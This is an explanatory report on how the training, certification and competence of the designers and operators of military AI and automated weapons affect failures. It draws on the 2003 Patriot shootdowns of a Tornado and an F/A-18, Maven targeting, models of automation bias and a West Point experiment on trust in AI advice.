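# Training and competence of the people who design and operate military AI systems

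## Military AI systems, the people behind them, and how they fail together

A military AI system is a weapon, or a tool that helps people make decisions about weapons, in which software does some of the sensing, identifying, recommending or engaging. Armed forces had such systems long before the current wave of AI. The older ones follow fixed rules written by engineers, while many newer ones use machine learning, in which software learns patterns from large sets of examples. People still do some of the work with both kinds, so when a system attacks the wrong target, someone has to establish whether the machine malfunctioned, the crew made a mistake, or the two were poorly matched. Better training can prevent only the failures that more skilled designers or operators would have avoided.

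### What the person does

Automated air defence is the oldest and most widespread kind of military AI system. These systems find, track and, if necessary, shoot down airborne attackers. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) reports that at least 89 militaries have them. The best-documented is Patriot, a ground-based missile battery that the US Army first fielded in January 1984. Its radar detects an object, and its computer estimates what the object is from its behaviour. The crew sees a symbol on a screen, coloured green for friendly, amber for unknown or red for hostile. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) describe two jobs at the console. A tactical control officer identifies the object and decides whether to engage, while an assistant helps with the track information and fires the missile. Aegis does comparable work aboard US Navy warships, linking the ship's radar,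 computers and missiles. In both systems, the crew spends most of its time watching and contributes information the computer lacks, such as a flight plan or a radio call.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* shows how widely the human role varies among drones. A human pilot flew earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a small drone that dives onto its target and explodes, giving up control only for the final dive. The Altius, made by the US company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final call on whether to attack. Russia's V2U, which appeared in February 2025, can reportedly choose and attack targets without an operator. For a weapon like that, the last people whose skill matters are those who built it and those who decided where to launch it.

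Targeting aids are decision-support systems, which recommend or rank options for a person to accept or reject. They do not fire anything themselves. The leading American example is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it is used. Image-recognition software spots a possible target in live drone or satellite video and draws a yellow box around it. An analyst checks the label. The software then proposes and ranks weapons or aircraft that could make the strike. The user compares them by time, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result, all on one screen.

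Maven is now very widely used. American forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, and it has roughly 80,000 users, according to CSIS. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October. Sources disagree about whether it makes targeting better as well as faster. CSIS holds that it can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that it had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. As evidence of productivity, CSIS reports that in exercises a targeting cell of about 20 people matched one that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. It offers no comparable figure for accuracy, so its claim about rigour is less well supported than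 its claim about speed.

### Approving a shot and vetoing one

In fully manual operation, a person finds the target, aims and fires. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on the Patriot system, describes in *Patriot Wars* two modes that automate more of this work. In semi-automatic mode, the computer does much of the tracking and calculation, but the battery will not fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

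The names of the Patriot system's operating modes can mislead. After Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, the US Army restricted crews to "manual mode" against aircraft. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* explains that in this mode the computer still detects and tracks the target, and a human decides whether and when to fire. That is close to what Hawley calls semi-automatic. Against ballistic missiles, crews typically still use automatic mode, because the engagement is too fast and complicated for a person to take part in each step.

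Asking what happens if the person does nothing is a more reliable way to sort these arrangements. The table lists the five levels of human control that Bode and Watts adapt from the roboticist Noel Sharkey and adds the answer for each.

| Division of labour | If the person does nothing |
| --- | --- |
| A person deliberates about a specific target, then attacks | No attack |
| A person chooses from a list that software suggests | No attack |
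| Software selects the target and waits for approval | No attack |
| Software selects the target and allows a limited time for a veto | The attack goes ahead |
| Software selects and attacks with no human involvement | The attack goes ahead |

An operator who freezes or is busy with another screen therefore prevents firing in the third row and permits it in the fourth. In practice the difference between those rows can be small. Bode and Watts found that when air defence runs at machine speed, formal approval can become a time-limited veto, because the crew has only moments to object. The popular phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" do little to clarify the difference, since Bode and Watts class the third row as "on the loop" and Just Security calls it "in the loop".

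In supervisory control, a person monitors an automated process and steps in only when needed. Hawley argues that this is harder than doing the task by hand, because people are poor at staying alert through long uneventful stretches and then rebuilding a picture of the situation in time to intervene. Hawley accepts that a crew facing a mass missile attack may need to let the system operate automatically, but criticizes Patriot's automatic mode because it is close to all-or-nothing and gives the operator few points at which to influence an engagement under way.

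### From requirement to trigger

A designer here is anyone who shapes the system before use, including the officials who write requirements, engineers, people who assemble data and build models, interface designers and testers. An operator is anyone who runs the system or acts on its output, including crew members, analysts and the commander who approves a strike. This definition of operator is broader than the one in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the main US policy on such weapons, whose glossary limits the term to a person who operates a platform or weapon system. A commander who accepts a Maven recommendation needs judgement about the software as much as the analyst who forwarded it.

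Suppose a battery shoots down a friendly jet that was diving towards its own airfield. Years earlier, an official had required the fastest possible response to incoming missiles without asking how many friendly aircraft would be flying nearby. To meet the requirement, an engineer wrote a rule that classified as a missile anything that descended fast and steeply and did not answer an identification signal. Somebody who had spent time with pilots would have known that jets dive and transponders fail. (In a machine-learning system, the same error can occur when the person assembling the training examples includes too few diving jets.) The interface designer put the word "missile" on the screen without showing the evidence for it. The testers ran scripted trials in which every transponder worked, and the instructors drilled crews to act on the label quickly. On the day, the commander chose automatic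 mode although nobody expected a missile attack. The operator had ten seconds to stop the launch and did not, having seen the label be right for months.

An inquiry will probably start with that operator, the seventh person in the story who could have prevented the death. Skill earlier in the process is worth more, because a better rule protects every crew that uses the battery, but it has to be applied at the right time. Hawley describes US weapons development as an "irreversible waterfall" that runs from requirements through building and testing to fielding, with rarely the time or money to go back. Even a very good tester may therefore find the fault in the rule and not get it fixed.

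Some protections depend little on anyone's alertness in those ten seconds. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes limits on the weapon, limits on the environment in which it operates, and control through human-machine interaction. In the invented case, designers could have barred automatic fire along the approach to a friendly airfield, or commanders could have routed aircraft away from the battery, so that safety did not depend on the operator's veto alone.

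### Kinds of failure, and kinds of qualification

The Department of Defense lists human error, faulty human-machine interaction and malfunctions as separate causes of failure, alongside others such as jamming and coding errors. The differences are easiest to see in simple invented examples.

In a malfunction, the system departs from its specification. For example, a software fault might duplicate one aircraft's track, so that the screen shows a second aircraft that does not exist. In an operator mistake, the system works but the operator errs, for example by selecting the wrong symbol when the screen correctly shows an airliner beside a hostile drone. A human-machine error can happen even when the software works as designed and the crew follows its training. For example, software might be specified to mark as hostile everything that fails to answer an identification signal, while the crew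 has been taught that "hostile" means a confirmed enemy. If a friendly helicopter with a dead transponder flew past, the crew would shoot it down.

Under the first definition, a malfunction is a departure from the specification, so a system that follows a bad specification does not malfunction. The diving jet described above was lost without any malfunction, and an inquiry that looked only for broken parts and careless crews would overlook the requirement writer and the engineer.

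People also confuse training, competence and certification when they discuss remedies. Training is instruction that somebody has received. Competence is the demonstrated ability to do the task to a standard in realistic conditions. Certification is a formal finding that a person, crew or system meets a stated standard, made by someone with authority to refuse it. An analyst who sits through a two-week course has had training. If the same analyst then picks out planted errors in an unscripted exercise, that is evidence of competence, and certification follows if an examiner who could have failed the analyst signs the result. A person can be trained or even certified without being competent. Hawley found that Patriot training before 2003 focused on getting crews certified for duty and too little on the skill that certification was supposed to confirm. US policy allows the same problem to recur,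 because the Department of Defense requires the armed services to certify that operators "have been trained", which confirms that they received instruction but is only indirect evidence of their ability.

### A simple model of operator skill

An operator can rely on a system's recommendations too much or too little. Automation bias is relying on an automated output more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, divide it into errors of commission, where the person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where the person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. Algorithm aversion is rejecting an output that is correct or more reliable than the alternative. Kahn and colleagues classify the 1988 destruction of Iran Air Flight 655 as algorithm aversion. In their account, the Aegis system aboard the USS Vincennes had correctly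 identified a civilian airliner, and the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it. Calibrated reliance falls between the two and means accepting or rejecting outputs according to how reliable the system is in the conditions at hand.

A little arithmetic shows what an operator's skill can and cannot do. Say a system makes N recommendations, of which a share p is wrong. The operator catches a wrong one with probability c and rejects a right one with probability f. Then:

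- wrongful acceptances = N·p·(1−c)
- wrongful rejections = N·(1−p)·f

Take 1,000 recommendations of which 5 per cent are wrong, so 50 bad ones and 950 good ones.

| Case | p | c | f | Wrongful acceptances | Wrongful rejections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator accepts everything | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Strong operator | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 10 | 19 |
| Weak operator | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 40 | 19 |
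| Operator rejects one in five at random | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 40 | 190 |
| Weak operator, better machine | 0.025 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 20 | 19.5 |

The strong operator accepts 10 bad recommendations and the weak one accepts 40, while each rejects 19 good ones. If each recommendation is a target, the weak operator allows 30 more wrong strikes. The weak operator adds little protection, since about 4.1 per cent of the recommendations that person accepts are wrong, compared with 5 per cent when nobody checks.

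The random rejecter catches exactly as many errors as the weak operator but rejects ten times as many good recommendations. A high c alone therefore doesn't show skill, since anyone can reach c = 1 by rejecting everything. Skill is the gap between c and f, which a test that plants only wrong recommendations cannot measure. The last row shows the designers' contribution. Halving the machine's error rate reduces the number of wrong recommendations the weak operator accepts by as much as raising c from 0.2 to 0.6 would.

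These numbers are neither fixed nor independent, though the calculation treats them as if they were. c falls when workload rises, and also when the system performs well. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Hawley saw the same tendency in air defence, where operators became complacent after long periods of reliable running. This can cancel an engineering improvement entirely. If designers halve p from 0.05 to 0.025 but complacency lowers the operator's c from 0.8 to 0.6, the number of wrongful acceptances stays at 10.

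The mode of control also matters. An operator with no time to respond in effect has c = 0 and f = 0 under a veto arrangement, because everything goes through, and c = 1 and f = 1 under an approval arrangement, because nothing does. The formulas give every error the same weight, although missing a missile and bombing a house cause very different losses. They also ignore threats that the software never flagged, where errors of omission occur.

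Operators and designers both affect c. Designers set p through their rules and data, and they also change c and f by choosing what evidence appears beside a recommendation and how many seconds the operator has to read it. A low c may therefore reflect a poor operator, or a good one whose screen hides the evidence that would have revealed the error.

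## What an operator of an automated weapon must be able to do

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. These losses are the best-documented evidence of what an operator must be able to do, because British and American boards investigated them and a team of Army researchers then spent several years studying the Patriot crews' part in them.

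*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) argues that examiners must judge competence on the whole job, not task by task, because a trainee can pass every item on a task list and still be "clueless" about fighting an air battle. A Patriot operator's job is essentially to decide within seconds whether to accept the computer's label for an object.

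### The Tornado

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, notes that Patriot's job in this war was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned air defence role, though it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which aircraft launch to home in on a radar and destroy it.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes how a Patriot missile crew shot down the jet in the early hours of 23 March, local time. The Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait and had just begun its descent, at about 17,900 feet, when the Patriot radar picked it up. The crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The jet's flight path met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so the crew saw the symbol for one coming directly at them. They sent an identification friend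 or foe (IFF) challenge, an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired, as their self-defence rules allowed, and the missile instantly killed both men aboard the Tornado.

Accounts differ on how long the crew had. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds, and the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, which supports such systems, also describes a track that seemed seconds from impact. The two figures may measure different things, such as the whole time the track was visible and the time left once the label appeared, but neither the ministry nor Hawley explains the figure given. The difference matters because the British board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the jet if the crew had waited for its flight path to change.

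### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode, but nothing would fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Hawley thinks commanders wanted a second look before each shot.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. Two batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile to their command centre, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. There was no missile, and Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director, the officer controlling the batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptors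 were a newer type with their own seekers, designed to destroy a target by hitting it. With no missile to find, they homed in on White's jet and shot it down.

An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the director, saying there had been enough evidence to abort the shot after launch. Hawley calls that hindsight bias. The director either did not know or forgot under pressure that "ready" in automatic mode meant "fire".

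The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives a slightly different official account. US Central Command, which ran the war, found that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the F/A-18 for a missile. If Hawley is right, the symbol on their screens never represented the jet, so skill at telling jets from missiles would not have exposed the error. The operators would have had to suspect that the target was false. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) reports a similar explanation from Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and long-standing critic of Patriot, who suggested that batteries close together picked up each other's radar signals and generated false targets.

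The two cases required different abilities. The crew in the Tornado case needed to know what the software could misclassify as a missile, and to have some information about the airspace from another source. The tactical director needed to know what the system would do next. Both also had to be willing to hold fire while they checked.

### Two wrong shots in eleven

US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, by Hawley's count. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two (18 per cent) were against friendly aircraft.

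Eleven engagements is a very small sample, and they were not independent, because the batteries shared software and doctrine and commanders changed the procedures between the two losses. If they had been independent, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying rate of wrong shots would run from about 2 to 52 per cent. A very low rate is still hard to believe, since with a true rate of 1 per cent, two or more wrong shots would occur in only about one in 190 samples of 11 engagements. The sample cannot show that poor training caused the wrong shots, because nobody has a matching set of engagements by better-trained crews.

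An operator needs to know how many friendly aircraft are flying for each enemy missile, because when aircraft far outnumber missiles, even a low error rate per flight can make many missile symbols false. According to the Defense Science Board, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of major combat, so Patriot shot down roughly one friendly flight in 20,000. If the software mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would show about four false missiles over that period alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of the missile symbols would be wrong. An operator who had heard that the software was 99.99 per cent accurate on aircraft could understandably conclude that a missile symbol was almost certain to be a missile, and shoot down a friendly aircraft as a result.

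### What the Army's researchers found

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, was worried by what the boards had found. He complained of a "lack of vigilance" among operators, a poor grasp of what their displays showed and an "absolute trust in automation". In an email he described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He asked the Army Research Laboratory to find out how the air defence branch had got into this position.

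Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn of 2004 on the question. They read documents from the boards of inquiry, interviewed people around Fort Bliss and watched crews train and operate. Their explanation, as Hawley lays it out, starts long before the war:

- Designers automated whatever they could and left operators to handle the rest, without establishing what "the rest" was or whether people could do it.
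- Operational tests showed that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft. Designers did not fully fix this, and the warning did not reach operator training.
- After the 1991 Gulf War, air defence culture emphasised "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".
- Training consisted largely of drills, and units judged crews on whether they performed the drills correctly.
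- Routine postings put inexperienced people in key positions, both in the battery's control station and at battalion headquarters.

According to this account, when the war began, crews were already primed to accept whatever the computer recommended. Hawley warns against blaming them, since they did as the Army had taught them.

Some of the crews' trust in Patriot rested on a Gulf War success rate that may have been false. President George H. W. Bush said in 1991 that Patriot had hit 41 of 42 Iraqi Scud missiles. According to MIT Technology Review, a congressional investigation concluded a year later that it had downed no more than four of 47.

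The inquiry is limited as evidence because Vane and Hawley both had views on the problem before the inquiry began. Vane had already named it, and Hawley had been warning about it since 1992. But a warning written 11 years early deserves some credit. Hawley recalls a senior warrant officer from the Army's investigation saying that the old paper had "predicted everything that happened". Hawley, though, holds that specialists can foresee the kinds of error people will make but not how many or when.

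The team also had no comparison group, which is a harder problem. The Army deployed up to 40 Patriot fire units to the war, and the faults Hawley describes ran through the whole branch. Those faults could have raised the risk everywhere, but they cannot explain why these batteries fired on friendly aircraft and the others did not. The explanation has to come from local details, such as a silent transponder or a false track.

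### Supervising is a different job

An operator who tracks aircraft by hand builds a picture of the sky while doing the work, but the supervisor of an automated system has to build it from the computer's output. Psychologists call this picture situation awareness and divide it into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. A screen full of symbols gives the supervisor at most the first of these.

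Supervisors also face what Hawley and colleagues describe as a Catch-22. Designers automate a task because they believe the machine does it better than a person, then leave a person in place to notice when the machine is wrong. Noticing this requires at least as much understanding as doing the task, but routine supervision offers little chance to acquire it. Trainees on a manual system move from easy cases to harder ones, whereas an automated system handles the easy cases itself and can hide the raw cues from which a beginner would learn to tell a jet from a missile. Hawley and colleagues therefore ask whether operators should first learn on a less automated system.

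Hawley remarked that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "de facto" fully automated. A Patriot crew in semi-automatic mode formally decides whether to fire, but if it approves every missile symbol because it has no grounds for doing anything else, the outcome depends on the software alone. In the simple model of operator skill, c and f are then both zero, and removing the crew would change only the time it takes to fire. Hawley and colleagues therefore reserve the phrase "positive human control" for firing decisions that come from conscious problem solving, which excludes a crew that merely goes along with the computer.

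Hawley is no longer sure what an adequately trained crew would mean, and considers it in many respects unreasonable to ask people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

### Routine drills and adaptive expertise

The Army's board of inquiry criticised Patriot training for "rote drills" and judged the system "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Drills are a sensible way to teach people to set up a launcher, where speed matters and the steps come in a fixed order, but deciding whether a track is a missile has no such order.

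Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, distinguish two levels of ability. Routine expertise is reliable performance when the situation is what it appears to be. Adaptive expertise is the ability to notice that a situation is unusual, stop acting automatically and work out what is going on.

They explain the difference with a model of decision making from the psychologist Gary Klein. Experts under time pressure usually recognise a pattern from cues, recall what worked when they last saw it, and imagine the action to check that it fits, rather than listing and comparing options. This is fast, but it depends on the patterns a person has stored. A crew that has only ever drilled on real threats has one pattern for a steep, fast, silent track, and one response. To hold fire on the Tornado, the crew would have needed a second pattern,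 a friendly jet with a dead transponder on its way down to land.

The Defense Science Board recommended training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Hawley and Mares agree, but they warn that replaying the events of 2003 is not enough, because the diving jet becomes a routine drill once trainees have met it a few times, and the next war will bring a different surprise. They estimate that a scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same group, because trainees start to game it. They recommend long practice on increasingly unfamiliar problems, in intact crews, with an expert on hand to explain straight away why each decision was right or wrong.

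Learning these skills takes time, and the US Army allowed little of it. Hawley and colleagues estimated that a US officer could go from novice to qualified Patriot tactical control officer in about eight months, and that an enlisted operator could qualify as the officer's assistant in about nine. An Israeli Patriot officer needed at least 31 months, and an American air traffic controller needed 28 to 40. Research on expertise suggested that any complex activity requires at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years. The US Army therefore qualified its operators much faster than organisations doing similar work. The study compares durations and not error rates, so it does not show that longer training prevents wrong shots. Hawley and colleagues also do not claim that the Israelis or the controllers have found the right length.

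Formal qualification hid gaps in Patriot crews' expertise. People in the branch described the entry-level test, Table VIII, to the researchers as a "learners permit". Hawley and Mares describe a battalion programme that put soldiers through Table VIII within 180 days of arrival and through the most advanced test, Table XII, within 270. They thought the programme was well designed but that 270 days was too short to develop the expertise the job requires.

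### The retraining that did not work

The Army developed a software upgrade, Post-Deployment Build 6, to correct many of the faults that had appeared in 2003. From autumn 2005 to summer 2006 it trained a unit to test the upgrade, and Hawley's team observed. The unit completed its training events, but individuals and crews did not reach their performance objectives. Standards were inadequate, feedback was poor and the schedule put too little emphasis on fighting the air battle. In the test, crews shot down simulated friendly aircraft, and conditions that make such errors more likely, such as dropped tracks and lost network connections, were "still all-too-frequent".

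This is the most useful evidence on what training can do. It shows that a motivated army with the boards' findings in hand could run a full training programme and get little competence out of it. The programme repeated faults the researchers had already described, so its failure does not show that operators are untrainable. It is not a reliable test of the software either, because when crews are poorly prepared, nobody can tell whether a bad result comes from the crew or the machine. Hawley also saw testers rewriting the script to work around what crews could not do.

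Hawley also found an administrative reason why training problems persist. When an Army test exposes a hardware or software fault, the programme manager has to produce a plan to fix it, and an independent evaluator follows its progress. The evaluator judged that no one could require the same of the commands responsible for training, which could be told about a problem and do nothing.

*Not by widgets alone* (Hawley, Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes an added control called Weapon Safe, which, when on, prevents the system from firing until an operator explicitly consents. Crews therefore no longer need the standby trick that went wrong with the F/A-18. Instructors began to use incidents like those of 2003 and to teach operators how to query the system about its classifications. Hawley's team also demonstrated expert-coached practice with soldiers from an operational unit and reported positive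 results. Units could then acquire the extra training equipment, but there was little follow-up on the coaching, which the team considered the most important part.

Hawley judged that by 2017 courses were still not substantially longer and operators still moved on before they became proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. Combat offers little further evidence, because after the second shootdown the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence, and had not returned it by 2017. Any drop in Patriot's shootdowns of friendly aircraft under those rules might be due to the restriction rather than the training.

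### Would better training have prevented the shootdowns?

For the answer to be yes, all of the following have to be true:

1. The operators lacked an ability that training can provide.
2. Evidence that the shot was wrong was within their reach.
3. They had time to use it.
4. They were free to hold fire.
5. The Army could have delivered training that produced the ability.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked the ability to recognise false alarms and the threats specific to Iraq. The Ministry of Defence describes them as fully trained, but their training had concentrated on generic threats instead.

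The crew had little evidence to go on. The Tornado's transponder was not responding, most likely because of a power failure that gave no cockpit warning. The battery could send encrypted IFF challenges, but it had not loaded the codes for the simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The crew could otherwise draw only on background knowledge. A crew that knew how broad the missile criteria were, how often IFF failed and that jets were coming in to land at Ali Al Salem would have had reason to doubt the label. That might have been enough to make them wait, and a short wait would probably have corrected it.

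Whether the crew could safely have waited depends on whether they had a minute or ten seconds. The rules permitted them to fire but, as far as we can tell from the British summary, did not require them to. But a crew that waits when the missile really is an anti-radiation missile may lose its radar and be killed, and all their training had taught them to engage early. Better training would have improved the Tornado's chances of survival, but it is hard to say more than that.

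The argument for training is stronger in the F/A-18 case, although the skill involved was much simpler. The tactical director needed to know only that the batteries were in automatic mode and that a launcher brought to ready would fire, not how to recognize a false track. An instructor could teach that in an afternoon, but no school course could have covered it because the standby arrangement had been improvised less than two weeks earlier. The director needed a briefing and a rehearsal when commanders changed the procedure. Weapon Safe later provided the same protection by design, without relying on anyone's memory.

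Advocates of training tend to overlook the last condition. The programme of 2005 and 2006 suggests that more of the Army's usual training would have made little difference. Better training has to be longer, with expert coaching and crews that stay together, and the Army still had not adopted this approach 14 years after the shootdowns.

### How much the other inquiries leave to training

The Defense Science Board mainly stressed other causes. It found that encrypted IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, said in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) that joint tests had already revealed identification problems at the start of the 1990s. The panel also found that air defence systems did not share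 data well enough, which left a Patriot battery "very much alone". Patriot's displays, software and largely automatic operation, it found, suited heavy missile attacks much better than a sky full of friendly jets.

| Account | Main causes | What it leaves to training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ministry of Defence (Tornado only) | Eight contributory factors, including missile criteria, rules of engagement, IFF faults and aircraft routing | Part of one factor, which it shares with firing doctrine |
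| Defense Science Board | Poor IFF, poor data sharing, unsuitable operating philosophy and software | Part of the remedy for the operating philosophy, alongside new software and displays |
| Postol, in MIT Technology Review | Radar interference and faulty homing by interceptors | Very little |
| Hawley | Decisions by designers, trainers and commanders over many years | One of two main remedies, alongside redesigned operator control |
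| Army board, as quoted by Hawley and colleagues | The quoted criticism concerns drill-based training and a low standard for crews | A large share |

A factor that is one of eight does not necessarily carry an eighth of the blame. The British board concluded that a reply from the Tornado's encrypted IFF would have prevented the engagement, but tighter missile criteria, a different route home or a crew that waited might also have done so. When several measures could each have prevented an accident, showing that one would have worked does not prove that its absence was the main cause. The sources' interests may also have shaped their accounts. Raytheon, which builds Patriot, pointed to shortfalls that extended beyond its own product, and a laboratory that studies human performance was likely to find problems in that area. The Defense Science Board had less at stake, and it cautioned that there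 was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

Engineering fixes look like the better remedy for the faults that investigators could identify. A cockpit warning for a dead transponder protects the aircraft from every battery it flies past, including those with weak crews. Operators are most valuable against faults that nobody has identified yet. John Pike, a defence analyst quoted by MIT Technology Review, said that the Army had never planned to operate so many Patriot batteries so close together and had not trained that way in peacetime. If interference between the batteries did create the false missile, designers and instructors had not prepared for it with a rule or a drill. The last safeguard was a person who might have asked whether the missile was real, but under the procedure that person received an order that fired the weapon before anyone could find out.

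## Relying on the machine too much or too little, and whether training helps

Patriot crews trusted their computer too readily in 2003, and the Army's own researchers traced much of that trust to the way the Army had trained them. Many people who write about military AI conclude that better training will produce operators who know when to doubt the machine. Their argument has three premises:

1. Training improves an operator's understanding of the system.
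2. Operators who understand a system rely on it about as much as its accuracy warrants.
3. This calibration survives combat.

Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, use the example of military aviation, where crews learn to read and trust their instruments through constant practice and assessment. They would also teach operators about behavioural adaptation, the habit of taking more risks with technology that feels safe. Drivers with anti-lock brakes, for example, drove faster and closer to the car in front. Christianson and colleagues think people who know about this habit can correct it in themselves.

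In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) argues that armed forces have unusual control over their users through testing, doctrine and rigorous training, and could therefore manage over-reliance better than companies do. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) are more cautious in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*. They warn that even knowledgeable users can make obvious errors, and they recommend changes to design and procedures as well as training.

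### The West Point experiment

The best military evidence comes from West Point, the US Army's officer academy. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues invited 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course to join a survey experiment, and the 236 who completed it earned a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of the course's points. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public who had done the same task in 2022 as part of a larger survey in nine countries. To match the cadets, all 702 were aged 25 or under and had been to university.

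Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile by comparing its wing taper, wing tips and tail with a guide. They began with five practice rounds with no time limit and immediate feedback. In the next ten rounds, they had ten or seven seconds to answer. After answering, they usually saw a recommendation from a "team member" and could keep or change their answer.

The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it, and whether the advice was right or wrong. This made eight conditions, and in a ninth the participant received no advice. To measure errors, the researchers looked only at AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could check it against the picture. In the harder rounds, an entire feature could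 be hidden.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to a correct AI answer, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
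| Changed answer when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Average practice score | 77% | 52% |
| AI background, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

The first row understates how often people followed wrong advice, because it includes rounds in which the AI was right. The second row leaves those rounds out and adjusts for age, sex, practice score, AI background and attitudes to AI. On both measures, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

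The true gap between cadets and the public may be wider. The task had only two possible answers, so anyone whose first answer was wrong already agreed with the wrong advice and could not switch to it. If first answers were as accurate as they had been during practice, cadets could have switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 77 per cent of the wrong-advice rounds, and the public in only 52 per cent. On that rough estimate, cadets gave up a correct answer about 11 per cent of the time when the AI contradicted it, and the public about 35 per cent.

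The near-identical figures for rejecting correct advice probably mean very little. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should have been about 524 relevant rounds, and Kahn and colleagues report 516. Their percentages must therefore cover every such round, including those where the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. The AI was right in about half of them, or 258, and the researchers counted 229 cases of algorithm aversion. Cadets who scored 77 per cent in practice are very unlikely to have overruled correct advice nearly nine times in ten, so most of the 229 must be cases where the cadet had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues infer that whatever protected cadets from wrong advice did not make them more willing to accept good advice, but these figures neither support nor refute that.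 They do acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in the cadet's first answer.

Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still in testing, while the public barely distinguished between the two. (Overall switching rates in the paper's summary tables are about twice those in its text, so the comparison between groups is more dependable than the rates themselves.) Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of calibrated reliance, and it was a sensible response to what the cadets knew. But right and wrong advice came up at random, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. The cadets were responding to a label, and a supplier could win the same extra trust by overstating how well its system had been tested.

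### Why the cadets did better

About 14 per cent of the West Point cadets answered both questions in a short AI quiz correctly, compared with 0.3 per cent of the 9,000 adults in the original survey. The cadets were also more excited about AI than the matched public group, but less inclined to think it more accurate than people. West Point's teaching about AI may explain these differences, but 59 per cent of the cadets were studying science or engineering, compared with 36 per cent of the public group, and everyone had had three more years of exposure to AI by the time the cadets were surveyed.

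The evidence for the second premise is weaker. Kahn and colleagues found that AI background did not predict whether people followed wrong advice (a coefficient of 0.069 with a standard error of 0.116), but that West Point cadets had about 60 per cent lower odds of making this error. Something about the cadets protected them, but the results don't identify AI training as the cause, and Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove it was.

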